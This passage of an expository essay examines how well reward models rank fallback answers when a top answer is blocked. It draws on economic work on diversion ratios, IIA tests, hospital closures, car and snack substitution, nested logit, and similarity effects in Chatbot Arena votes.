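The first column is encouraging for factual questions, at least for the better models. It understates how often removing one option would be safe, since a model fails if it ranks even one right answer below a wrong one. The second column shows that the models often put large gaps between equally good answers. These gaps don't harm a system that only needs a right answer, but they mean a big drop in score from first place to second isn't good evidence of a big drop in quality.

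One of their examples asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 and offers six right names and two wrong ones. ArmoRM puts four right names at the top, led by Novak Djokovic. If a user rejected those four, the next name would be Jack Sock, which is wrong, even though two right names remain. Skywork V1 puts five right names first and then Sock, just ahead of Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It also scores Djokovic 14.1 points above Farah's partner, Juan Sebastián Cabal, and Cabal only 3.4 points above Sock, so the gap between two right answers is about four times the gap between a right answer and a wrong one.

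Viswanathan and colleagues suggest grouping answers with similar scores and giving each group a single reward. In their experiments, this often improved reinforcement learning and never made it significantly worse. Grouping looks less suitable for choosing fallbacks. With it, the share of prompts on which Skywork V1 ranked every right answer above every wrong one fell from 99.0% to 74.5%, presumably because a right answer and a wrong one can end up with the same reward.

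### The order inside a trained language model

A system that resamples when its first answer is blocked relies on the language model's own probabilities, so their order matters too. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested whether language models tuned on preferences give higher probability to the answers that people prefer, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). Some of the models were trained with RLHF and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the votes without a separate reward model. Most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly in common preference datasets.

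The UltraFeedback dataset has four answers to each prompt, compared by GPT-4. Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the language model's probabilities put all four in the same order as GPT-4 did. Across 14 models, the success rate was between 1.2% and 1.8%, or between 2.1% and 3.5% after an adjustment for length. A random order would be right 4.2% of the time (one in 24). Length is probably part of the explanation, because people often prefer longer answers, which have lower probabilities, but the adjusted rates are also below chance.

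The probabilities behind these figures also reflect the starting model, which often has the wrong order, and Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses it. The figures therefore don't show that reward models order answers badly. On another dataset, where four people judged each pair, they estimated how well a perfectly trained version of each model would order the answers. For one DPO model, Zephyr-7B, the estimate was between 90% and 100%, depending on the strength of the KL penalty, but the real model scored 42%. So it seems safer to rank a set of candidate answers with the reward model than to assume that the language model's next sample is its next-best answer.

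### Accuracy at different heights in the ranking

A single accuracy figure may not show where a reward model makes its mistakes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a particular distribution of answer pairs, and warns that a benchmark can mislead when its answers differ from those the language model currently writes. A reward model can do well at ranking good answers above bad ones but poorly at ranking good answers against each other, which is the comparison that decides most fallbacks.

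*Chasing the Tail* (2025) studied rewards based on rubrics, where a language model grades answers against written criteria. These rewards agreed with a stronger judge on 66% to 70% of pairs of answers from a weak model, but on only 40% to 49% of pairs from a better-trained model. Refining the rubrics with pairs of excellent answers helped most among the best answers. The result is only suggestive for standard reward models, because rubric scores are not Bradley-Terry scores and ties between them may explain some of the figures below 50%.

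Which region of the ranking matters also depends on how the developer uses the scores. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) sorted answers into bins by rank and built tests from different bins. Tests that paired middle-ranked answers with lower ones were better at predicting the results of best-of-N sampling, while tests that paired high-ranked answers with middle-ranked ones were better for reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each mistake by the harm it does during training, where some mistakes are harmless or even useful. The weighted measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. A developer choosing a reward model for fallbacks should be wary of such weights, because a mistake that does no harm in training could still decide what users get when the first answer is blocked.

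Some evidence also suggests that the very top of the list can be worse than the middle. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compared the scores that several leading reward models gave to right and wrong answers. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so most of the highest-scoring answers may be wrong. As the number of samples grew, best-of-N sampling often stopped improving or got worse, even though the samples were increasingly likely to include a right answer.

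A made-up case shows how this could affect a fallback. Suppose half of all answers are right, and that scores are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. About 69% of answers that score between 1 and 2 are then right, compared with only about 6% of those that score above 4. If a checker rejects an answer with a score of 5, the next-highest answer, at 4.5, is probably wrong too, and the system would do better to pick one from the middle of the list than to take the highest remaining score.

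### How to test a removal directly

No published study seems to have taken a trained reward model, removed the top answer to each prompt and checked whether the model's next choice was the one people preferred among the rest. Researchers could run much of this test on existing data. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) uses Preference Proxy Evaluations, a public collection that has 32 answers to each question, records which are correct and includes scores from 14 reward models. The collection covers five benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and science, with about 500 questions in each.

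The paper measures how good the top-scoring answer is. It compares each reward model with a rule that ignores the scores and always picks the answer in the same position, such as the seventh sample, using whichever position works best in hindsight. The reward model did worse than this rule in 30 of the 70 combinations of model and benchmark. Even allowing for the rule's hindsight, this is a poor result for the reward models' first choices, so their second choices are worth checking too.

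To run the removal test, a researcher would delete the top-scoring answer to each question and record whether the next one is correct. The results should be reported separately for questions where the deleted answer was right and questions where it was wrong. Deleting a right answer resembles a tool or product becoming unavailable, while deleting a wrong one resembles a filter blocking an answer for an error. Questions where the top answer was wrong are probably harder, so the fair comparison is with an answer picked at random from the 31 that remain. Every question in the collection has at least one correct answer, so one always remains when the deleted answer was wrong. Many of the 32 answers may repeat the same mistake, so a second version of the test could delete every answer that reaches the same result as the rejected one.

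UltraFeedback's rankings are a better starting point for testing preference, as opposed to correctness. A researcher could delete GPT-4's favourite answer to each prompt and measure how often the reward model's top choice among the other three matches GPT-4's. Random guessing would match a third of the time. For comparison, the researcher could instead delete GPT-4's least favourite answer, so that the reward model still chooses from three answers but the best one is among them.

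A single AI judge can't show what happens when people disagree, though. Testing that requires a dataset in which many people each rank the same answers. The researcher could then compare the reward model's fallback with the second choices of the people who ranked A first. The researcher could also use the same rankings to measure how common reversals like the one in the 45–40–10–5 population are. For each prompt, the researcher would fit one set of scores to all the pairs and another to the pairs without A. The measure would be how often the order of the remaining answers differs between the two sets.

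## Where people go when their first choice is removed

Economists already test where customers would go if a product disappeared. Competition authorities want to know this because a merger between two firms does the most harm when each is the other's main alternative.

### From shares to diversion ratios

The diversion ratio from option j to option k, written D(j→k), is the share of j's displaced choosers who move to k. Let s_j and s_k be the shares of all people who choose j and k from the full menu. If choices follow the strength-over-total rule, removing j raises k's share from s_k to s_k / (1 − s_j), a gain of s_j × s_k / (1 − s_j). Nobody who already preferred k has a reason to leave it, so the whole gain comes from the displaced choosers, who made up a share s_j of the population. Dividing the gain by s_j gives

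D(j→k) = s_k / (1 − s_j).

The right-hand side is also k's share among the people who did not choose j. Conlon and Mortimer (2021) explain in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* that using this share as a forecast assumes no selection, meaning that without j, the people who chose it would have chosen the other options in the same proportions as the people who did not.

A mixed logit drops that assumption. It divides the population into types, each with its own set of scores. Let π_i be the share of people who belong to type i, and s_ij the probability that a person of type i chooses j. Type i then supplies a share π_i × s_ij / s_j of j's choosers. The plain formula still holds within each type, so

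D(j→k) = Σ_i (π_i × s_ij / s_j) × s_ik / (1 − s_ij).

The two formulas can give very different answers. Suppose 10,000 people ask how to fix a bug, of whom 1,000 want only corrected code and 9,000 want an explanation. Answers A and B are corrected code, and answer C is an explanation. The people's first choices are as follows.

| Answer | People who want code | People who want an explanation | Everyone |
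|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 9 | 509 |
| B | 490 | 90 | 580 |
| C | 10 | 8,901 | 8,911 |

When A disappears, the plain formula predicts that 580 / 9,491, or 6%, of A's 509 choosers switch to B. But 500 of the 509 want code, and people who want code prefer B to C by 49 to 1, so the mixed formula predicts that 490 of the 509, or 96%, switch to B. The population as a whole is far from satisfying Luce's condition, even though each group within it satisfies the condition exactly.

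The mixed formula can also be written as the average diversion across the whole population plus a correction for the fact that j's choosers are not average. In this example the average is 10.7 percentage points and the correction is 85.6. The correction is large when the people most likely to choose j are also the most likely to choose k. Conlon and Mortimer note that the overall diversion ratio can never exceed the highest ratio for any single type, so a model can predict 96% only if it allows for a group with very lopsided tastes.

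Where people go also depends on why they leave. A small price rise mainly drives away people who care about price, whereas a removal displaces everyone. In one set of car data, Conlon and Mortimer found that the share of people who would give up on buying a car was around 30% lower when measured from second choices than from a small price change. Similarly, users who abandon an assistant's tool when it gets slower may want a different replacement from users who lose it in an outage.

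### Hospitals closed by disasters

Disasters make good removal tests because they close a hospital for reasons unrelated to what its patients think of it. Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, studied six hospitals closed by four disasters. The Northridge earthquake closed St. John's in Santa Monica in 1994, a tornado closed Sumter Regional in rural Georgia in 2007, Superstorm Sandy closed NYU Langone, Bellevue and Coney Island in New York in 2012, and another tornado closed Moore Medical Center near Oklahoma City in 2013.

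Researchers fitted eight models to admissions from before disasters that closed hospitals, and used them to predict where each closed hospital's patients would go. They calculated the observed diversion ratio to each rival as the rival's gain in share divided by the closed hospital's former share. For example, if a hospital with 10% of admissions closes and a rival goes from 20% to 24%, the diversion ratio is 40%. They left out the weeks around each disaster so that injuries from it wouldn't distort the figures.

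All eight models were versions of the logit. The simplest was a one-score model, which gave each hospital the same score for every patient in the area. Two others used travel time and hospital characteristics, such as teaching status and nurse numbers, without a separate constant for each hospital. The other five combined hospital constants with patients' locations, and most also let preferences vary with patient characteristics such as age or diagnosis. The most flexible sorted patients into narrow groups by postcode, severity of illness, age and diagnosis, and used each hospital's share of patients within each group.

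Across 94 diversion ratios, every model underpredicted the large ones. With the narrow-groups model, the shortfall grew by 3.5 percentage points for every 10 points of observed diversion, or by 4.3 points when the researchers excluded elective admissions. When 20% of the displaced patients went to a particular hospital, this model typically predicted about 15%. With the one-score model and the two models without hospital constants, the shortfall grew by about 6 points per 10.

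Models that predicted individual patients' choices better did not reliably predict diversion better. The narrow-groups model was the best of the eight at predicting which hospital each patient would use after a disaster, but on large diversions it did about as badly as a model with only hospital constants and travel time. Most details that help predict one person's choice may cancel out across the displaced group, while a taste the group shares does not. For the same reason, a reward model's accuracy on individual votes could be a poor guide to how well it ranks fallbacks.

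A hospital's patients may share a dislike of travel, which could explain why the models tended to predict too few patients going to nearby hospitals and too many to distant ones. The narrow-groups model overestimated diversion to the "outside option", a catch-all for hospitals with small local shares, by an average of 7.4 points. To test this explanation, Raval and colleagues added a random coefficient on travel time to one of the simpler models, which lets the dislike of travel vary between patients in ways that their records don't show. The bias fell by 20 to 25%. They had to use data from after the disasters to decide how much variation to allow, but the improvement remained when they set the amount for each closure using only data from the other closures.

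That still leaves at least three-quarters of the bias, and doctors may account for some of it. After Sandy, Lenox Hill Hospital welcomed doctors from NYU Langone, and 45% of the admissions by NYU's regular doctors took place there. The narrow-groups model predicted that Lenox Hill would get 7% of the displaced patients, but it got 20%. Many other doctors worked much less while their hospital was closed. Total admissions by regular doctors fell by 60% at NYU, 87% at Bellevue and almost 94% at Coney Island, which probably meant that many patients had to find a new doctor as well as a new hospital. Because the closures disrupted access to doctors as well as hospitals, the models would have made some of their errors even with data on every patient's second choice.

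Differences in doctors' referrals can also cause prediction errors, even when no doctor moves. Raval and colleagues give an example in which two doctors each treat half the patients. One refers 40% to the hospital that will close and 30% to each of hospitals A and B. The other refers 60% to the closing hospital, 40% to B and none to A. A prediction based on overall shares would send 30% of the displaced patients to A and 70% to B. The true figures are 20% and 80%, because the doctor who never uses A referred most of the closed hospital's patients.

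The evidence gave less support to other explanations. Five New York hospitals filled up after Sandy, which should have made the models overestimate diversion to them, but the models underestimated it for three and were about right for the other two. Excluding the most damaged postcodes made the bias larger, and adjusting for changes in patient mix barely affected it.

### Do more flexible predictors help?

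Modern reward models are neural networks, which are far more flexible than a typical logit. *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?* (Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson, 2021), a companion study of the same closures, tested whether flexibility helps when the available options change. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees, each predicted 46% of patients' choices correctly after the disasters, as did a logit that selected its own variables from a large set. A conventional econometric logit predicted 40% correctly, and always guessing the area's most popular hospital would have been right 29% of the time.

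The machine-learning models' advantage shrank among patients more likely to have used the closed hospital. Sumter Regional had handled half of all admissions in its area. Among patients there with at least a 50% predicted chance of using it, every machine-learning model did worse than the conventional logit. The conventional model assumes that travel time drives patients' choice of hospital, and this assumption seems to have become more useful as the available hospitals differed more from those in the training data.

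Accuracy on held-out data from before the disasters was a good guide to which models would do best afterwards, so ordinary validation is still a sensible way for developers to choose between models. But an average over all users can hide poor performance among those who need a fallback because they lost their favourite.

### What car buyers would have bought instead

Researchers can also ask people for their second choice. General Motors surveyed people who had registered a new vehicle in the 1993 model year and asked what they would have bought if their vehicle had not been available. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (2003), in *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data*, analysed 37,500 responses covering 203 vehicles. Of 137 buyers of the Jeep Grand Cherokee, 75 named the Ford Explorer. Buyers of the Chevrolet Cavalier were much more divided. Their most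 common answer, the Ford Escort, came from only 16 of 238.

Berry and colleagues compared several models' predictions for 17 vehicles, including ten cars. Two of the models were logits in which tastes varied only with recorded facts about households, such as income, age and family size. For all ten cars, from the tiny Geo Metro to a Lexus, both logits predicted that the most common second choice would be Ford's full-size pickup truck. Among the actual buyers of each car, the pickup ranked 25th or lower as a second choice.

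The full model also allowed for differences in taste that the survey did not record. It correctly predicted the most common second choice for 9 of the 17 vehicles, and its prediction never ranked below tenth in the data. A version that kept these unrecorded differences but left out the household facts got 12 right. This comparison somewhat overstates both models' accuracy, because the researchers fitted them to the same survey. But one of the two failed logits had also been fitted to the second choices, and it failed because no setting of its parameters could reproduce the pattern, not because it lacked data.

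The flexible model had the opposite problem. When Berry and colleagues tried to fit it to first choices alone, very different parameter values fitted almost equally well. All the buyers had faced the same menu, so their first choices contained little information about what they would choose if their favourite were unavailable. Data from several menus might have helped.

Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis (2023), in *Estimating Preferences and Substitution Patterns from Second-Choice Data Alone*, go further and leave out product characteristics altogether. They assume a limited number of types, give each type its own probability of choosing each product, and fit the model to market shares and second choices. With a single type, the model is a plain logit. They applied it to 318 vehicle models sold in the United States in 2015, using a survey of 53,328 buyers. Each buyer listed vehicles they had considered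 but not bought, and the first one listed was treated as their second choice.

The table gives the most common second choice for three vehicles, with the share that each version of the model assigns to it.

| Vehicle bought | Most common second choice | Survey | Plain logit | 15 types | 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | Subaru Legacy | 10.3% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| Ford F-Series pickup | Ram pickup | 24.6% | 0.9% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
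| Mercedes-Benz Sprinter van | Ford Transit Wagon | 66.7% | 0.6% | 33.6% | 51.7% |

The plain logit spreads buyers thinly over hundreds of vehicles, so it misses all three patterns. Fifteen types are enough to match the pattern for the pickups but not for the Accord. The vans are the most dramatic case, but the 67% figure is shaky because all the survey shares for the Sprinter are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that only about 12 of its buyers answered. The preliminary draft describes the model as matching the 67%, but the closest fit in the table is 52%.

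A leading model based on vehicle characteristics, fitted to many years of data, predicts that only 0.04% of Sprinter buyers would switch to the Transit Wagon. Conlon and colleagues observe that such models tend to predict too many switches to popular vehicles and too few to the closest substitutes. The hospital models erred in a similar way. A reward model might also pick a fallback with broad appeal when people who lost their first choice would prefer something closer to it.

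### Snacks taken out of vending machines

In *An Experimental Approach to Merger Evaluation*, Conlon and Mortimer (2013) removed six top-selling snacks from vending machines, one or two at a time, and tracked what people bought instead. The experiment measured actual purchases, which may differ from what people say they would buy. Conlon and Mortimer found substantial switching to the remaining products, and the amount differed significantly between manufacturers.

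*Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Mortimer, 2022) describes data from 66 vending machines in Chicago office buildings, where products including Snickers, Peanut M&M's and Doritos were removed for periods of two and a half to three and a half weeks. When Mortimer and colleagues fitted the limited-types model to these data, two or three types gave the best predictions for removals that the model had not seen. Those predictions were mostly more accurate than conventional models' fit to their own training data. One reason is that ingredients don't fully explain which snacks replace each other. In Mortimer's example, you can't tell from the ingredients whether Peanut M&M's or a Milky Way is the closer substitute for a Snickers.

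A small number of types also means that researchers don't need to remove every product. In simulations with 45 snacks, Conlon and colleagues gave their model the second choices for only six, eight or ten of them. With four or more types, the model predicted diversion from the other snacks well, and using ten snacks instead of six made little difference. This is encouraging for researchers who can remove only a few products, but the simulated populations had simple patterns of taste, and real ones may be messier.

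Vending machine sales figures record how many of each snack people bought, not who switched from what, so researchers have to estimate the diversion ratio from changes in the totals. This works if people who would have bought something else anyway still buy it. If removing Snickers changed their choices too, the calculation would wrongly count those changes as diversion.

### Testing for IIA

Removing real products is expensive, so economists have looked for ways to test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) with ordinary choice data. Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden proposed the best-known test in 1984. The analyst fits a logit to everyone's choices, then deletes one option along with everyone who chose it and fits the model again. If IIA holds, both fits estimate the same coefficients, and the results should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

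H = (b_R − b_F)ᵀ (V_R − V_F)⁻¹ (b_R − b_F),

where b_F and b_R are the coefficients from the full and reduced data and V_F and V_R are their estimated covariance matrices. In large samples, H follows a chi-squared distribution if IIA holds, so a large value is evidence against IIA. In smaller samples, V_R − V_F can fail to behave like a covariance matrix, and H can even come out negative.

This test drops the choices of everyone who picked the deleted option and checks for problems in the choices that remain, so it doesn't show where those people would go instead. It can detect a problem only if the model includes something that varies between people or occasions, such as price or travel time. If everyone sees the same menu and the model has only one free score per option, the test can't detect anything. For example, if 50 people choose A, 30 choose B and 20 choose C, deleting A and the people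 who chose it leaves 30 and 20. The fitted odds of B over C are three to two before and after the deletion, whatever A's choosers would have done.

A developer with a single score for each answer therefore needs to vary which answers people can choose from. The simplest design shows A, B and C to one random group and only B and C to another, then compares the odds of choosing B over C. Suppose half the people who see all three options choose A, and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) predicts that B will get 60% without A, but the true figure is 65%. Each group then needs about 2,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, partly because those who choose A add nothing to the comparison. Reward-model datasets often have one vote per pair of answers, which is far too few to test any single prompt this way.

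Combining many prompts would provide enough votes, but violations in opposite directions could cancel out. B might gain from A's removal on one prompt and lose on the next, leaving the average close to what IIA predicts. A better approach would be to predict in advance which answer should gain, such as the one closest to A in style, and test that prediction across prompts.

Testing IIA in full generality is much harder. In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2019), Arjun Seshadri and Johan Ugander proved that any general test with a low worst-case error rate needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of options. This is partly because there are so many possible menus. Sixteen answers can form 65,519 different menus of two or more, and a violation could consist of small deviations across many of them.

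Their result is less discouraging when the test covers only certain menus, such as pairs. A fallback test needs only the full menu and the same menu without its top option. Passing it would not show that IIA holds everywhere, but a developer who only wants to know what happens when A is blocked doesn't need to know that.

### From markets to written answers

Diversion works the same way for written answers as for hospitals or vans. If people differ in what they want, and those differences affect both their first and second choices, overall shares will be a poor guide to where people go when their first choice is removed. Preference data can easily contain such differences. HH-RLHF, for example, mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. People who lose their preferred cautious answer will probably choose another cautious one, even if a bolder answer is more popular overall.

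The sizes of the errors don't carry over to text. Hospital choice depends heavily on where patients live and who their doctors are, and neither has an obvious equivalent in text. Car buyers spend thousands of dollars and live with the result for years, while annotators may spend a minute on a choice that doesn't affect them. Annotators' votes could reflect more random error and less stable taste. If so, the plain formula would do better than it does for cars. It should also do better on factual questions, where most people want the same thing. If every type has the same choice probabilities, the mixed formula reduces to the plain one.

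Patients and shoppers also choose for themselves. If an assistant was sending everyone the same answer and that answer is removed, C is the best single fallback in the bug-fixing example, because nearly nine in ten people want it. Diversion ratios matter more when users pick from several answers or when the assistant knows something about what each user wants.

Giving the reward model a user profile may help, but the car data suggest that it won't always be enough. The logits included each household's income, age and family size and still predicted that people who bought small cars would switch to a pickup. An earlier choice can be more informative than a profile. In the bug-fixing example, a random user has a 10% chance of wanting only code, but a user who has just picked A has a 98% chance. If A is then unavailable, the assistant should offer B to that user, even though C is more than 15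 times as popular.

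## Options that resemble each other

In the bug-fixing example, almost everyone who lost answer A moved to answer B, because both were corrected code. The economist Gérard Debreu used resemblance to challenge Luce's theory in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example involved two recordings of the same piece of music, and later writers retold it with two buses of different colours and a train. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) describe the example as the best-known violation of Luce's model.

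### Two buses and a train

Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a red bus or a train, and the city then adds a blue bus. If the commuter doesn't care about colour, the train's share should stay at 50% and each bus should get 25%, as Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) explain in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*. Luce's condition rules this out because the odds of the red bus against the train would change from even to one to two. If every pair is evenly matched, Bradley-Terry gives all three options the same strength, so the strength-over-total rule predicts a share of one third for each.

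Suppose the red bus stops running. All of its passengers move to the blue bus, and the train stays at 50%. The Bradley-Terry scores correctly predict that the blue bus and the train will end up with equal shares, but they wrongly imply that a third of commuters took the red bus and that half of those switch to the train.

The error matters if an assistant knows that a user picked the red bus and has to find a replacement. Going by the scores, the train is as good a replacement as the blue bus, but this user would almost certainly prefer the blue bus.

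The psychologist Amos Tversky studied the general pattern in 1972. A new option takes choices mainly from the option it resembles, which is now called the similarity effect. Conversely, when an option disappears, people who preferred it tend to choose a similar one, as with the Ford pickup buyers who most often named a Ram pickup as their second choice.

### Near-copies compared directly

Resemblance also affects votes on pairs. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes an example it traces to the statistician L. J. Savage, in which a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell, and still can't decide between it and the pony, but immediately picks it over the first bicycle. Bradley-Terry can't reproduce these choices, because under that model, if the plain bicycle ties with the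 pony and almost always loses to the better bicycle, the better bicycle must almost always beat the pony.

Tversky and J. Edward Russo found the same pattern in 1969, when they asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates correctly picked it 85% of the time when the smaller rectangle had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when it had a different shape. Under Bradley-Terry, the two percentages should have been the same, because the inmates chose the two smaller rectangles equally often when comparing them with each other.

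He and Natenzon study a family of models that allows for this. The probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = F([u(i) − u(j)] / d(i, j)),

where u is the value of an option, d is the distance between two options, and F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. If two options are close together, d is small and even a slight difference in value produces a lopsided vote.

In these models, a majority prefers the higher-value option in every pair, so the same ranking is correct whichever option disappears. Bradley-Terry can still get that ranking wrong. In the population below, B and C are near-copies, and B is better than C.

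| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 5% | A | C | B |
| 5% | B | A | C |

Option C is an inferior near-copy of B. A beats B by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, while B beats C by 95 to 5. These results fit He and Natenzon's formula, with A having the highest value. But B's easy wins over C raise its average win rate to 67.5%, compared with 62.5% for A, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks B first. If an even better option D had beaten all three equally often and then disappeared, B would be the reward model's fallback, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

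### One parameter for both effects

Economists usually handle resemblance with a nested logit, which sorts options into groups called nests. Each nest has a dissimilarity parameter λ between 0 and 1. For a nest N, let S(N) be the sum of exp(r(j) / λ) over the nest's options on the menu. The probability of choosing option i from nest N is then

P(i | menu) = [S(N)^λ / sum of S(M)^λ over every nest M] × [exp(r(i) / λ) / S(N)],

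with each nest using its own λ. The first factor is the probability of choosing the nest, and the second is the probability of choosing i within it. The statistical guide *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* describes 1 − λ as a measure of how strongly the random parts of utility are correlated within a nest. When λ is 1 in every nest, there is no such correlation and the formula reduces to the plain logit.

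If only two options are on the menu and both belong to the same nest, the first factor is 1 and the log-odds between them are

[r(i) − r(j)] / λ.

A small λ therefore makes votes between near-copies more decisive and, on longer menus, makes near-copies compete mainly with each other. The table shows both effects, with the two buses in one nest and the train on its own. The first three columns of results assume that all three options have the same score. The last column shows the vote between two options in one nest whose score gap would give a 60–40 split under the plain logit.

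| λ | Share of each bus | Share of the train | Red-bus passengers who switch to the blue bus | Votes for the better near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 36% | 57% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 41% | 71% | 69% |
| Close to 0 | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A nested logit can also correct the ranking in the A, B and C example. If B and C share a nest with λ of about 0.07, the model reproduces all three votes exactly and gives A the highest score.

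Independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds within a nest, so the odds between two buses don't depend on what else is available. The odds between options in different nests depend only on the options in those two nests, as the lecture slides *Generalized Extreme Value Models* show. Removing the red bus therefore changes the odds between the blue bus and the train, but removing a ferry in its own nest does not.

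Deciding which options belong in the same nest is hard. Kovach and Tserenjigmid define two options as similar if the odds of choosing one over the other stay the same on every menu, which lets an analyst infer the nests from choices. This requires data from several menus, which reward-model datasets rarely have. It also places each option in only one nest, although an answer can resemble a second answer in content and a third in tone. A model that lets options belong to several nests is more realistic, but Kovach and Tserenjigmid show that it has no testable implications without restrictions on its parameters.

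### Related models on Chatbot Arena

The most direct evidence about language models comes from Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then fitted

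log-odds of i beating j = k × (s_i − s_j),

where s is a model's score and k depends on how the two models are related. They set k to 1 for unrelated pairs, so a higher value means that votes are more decisive than the scores imply. In a nested logit, k is 1/λ.

| Relation | k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
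| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

These effects are modest. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. In one of the clearer cases, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, excluding ties, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%.

The 2025 data cover different models and have only about a thirteenth as many votes. Taken together, the three multipliers differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004). But when Bakshi and colleagues required at least 50 votes per pair, as they had for the earlier data, each multiplier's interval reached or nearly reached 1. The newer results are consistent with the earlier ones but are not enough on their own to establish the effect for each relation.

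The main results leave out ties, which are more common between related models. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions of the same model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Counting a tie as half a win for each side lowers the 2023–24 multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The effect keeps the same direction, but its size for versions depends heavily on how ties are treated. Launch timing seems unlikely to explain the effect, because unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

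Bakshi and colleagues also measured how alike the models' answers were. Similar wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did. In the 2025 data, wording accounted for nearly all of the family effect, but in the older data the family labels still added information. The votes can't show why the effect occurs. Each voter may focus on the few details that differ, or voters may disagree about qualities that related models share, and those qualities cancel out when two related models are compared.

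### How much a correction helps

A multiplier only changes the scale, so it affects the predicted share of people who prefer each option but not which of two near-copies is ahead. On held-out votes from 2023–24, uncorrected scores put the log-odds between related options about 9% too close to zero. Correcting for decisiveness reduced this error to about 4%.

A correction with six extra parameters reduced the average prediction error by only about 0.1%, mostly because it predicted ties better. It hardly changed the leaderboard, partly because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues applied the correction to the 2025 models without refitting it, any improvement in predicting the winner between related models was too small for their test to establish.

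Direct votes are a simpler remedy. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 votes between a new version and the old one were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many were collected. If a developer expects to choose repeatedly between the same two fallbacks, such as two versions of a tool, it makes sense to have people compare them directly.

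### Adding a near-copy to a menu of three

Arena shows two answers at a time, so it can't test whether a near-copy takes votes from the answer it resembles. Bakshi and colleagues ran a separate experiment with four language models as judges. Eight other models answered 200 Arena prompts, and the judges picked the best of two or three answers, making 138,400 judgments in all.

The key comparison was between two menus. One had answers from a model, its sibling and an outsider. The other replaced the sibling's answer with one from an unrelated model of similar strength. Under Luce's condition, the odds of the outsider against the first model should be the same on both menus. If the sibling takes votes mainly from the first model, those odds should be higher when the sibling is present.

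When the researchers pooled choices over prompts, the outsider's log-odds were 0.10 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16. A shift of that size would turn an even split of votes between the outsider and the first model into 52.5% for the outsider. In the bus example, where two of three equally attractive options are perfect copies, the shift would be ln 2, or 0.69.

The average shift within individual prompts was 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09). Only two of the four judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, showed a clear shift, of 0.12 each.

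Pooling votes across prompts can create a similarity effect even if choices on every prompt satisfy Luce's condition exactly. Suppose half the prompts are about coding and half about writing. Two sibling models each have strength 3 on coding and 1 on writing, an outsider has strength 1 on coding and 3 on writing, and an unrelated model has strength 2 on both. When the menu contains the first sibling, the outsider and the unrelated model, each wins a third of the votes overall. When the second sibling replaces the unrelated model, the first sibling wins 31.4% and the outsider 37.1%, so the outsider's log-odds against the first sibling rise from 0 to 0.17.

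A similar effect probably explains part of the pooled result, because related models tended to do well on the same prompts. The mixed logit works the same way, with types of people in place of types of prompt.

Evidence from human choices is limited. Bakshi and colleagues also analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Ratings of related models' answers tended to rise and fall together, which is consistent with a nested logit. But the shift in choices was clear for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

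The votes on pairs also predicted choices from the longer menus poorly. For three of the four judges, nest parameters estimated from pairs predicted choices among three answers worse than assuming no similarity effect. The Arena multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a λ of 0.73. At that value, if an option were removed, leaving a near-copy and one other option, all equally attractive, about 60% of the people who had chosen it would move to the near-copy. That figure shouldn't be treated as a forecast, because it relies on the same extrapolation from pairs to longer menus.

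### From models to answers

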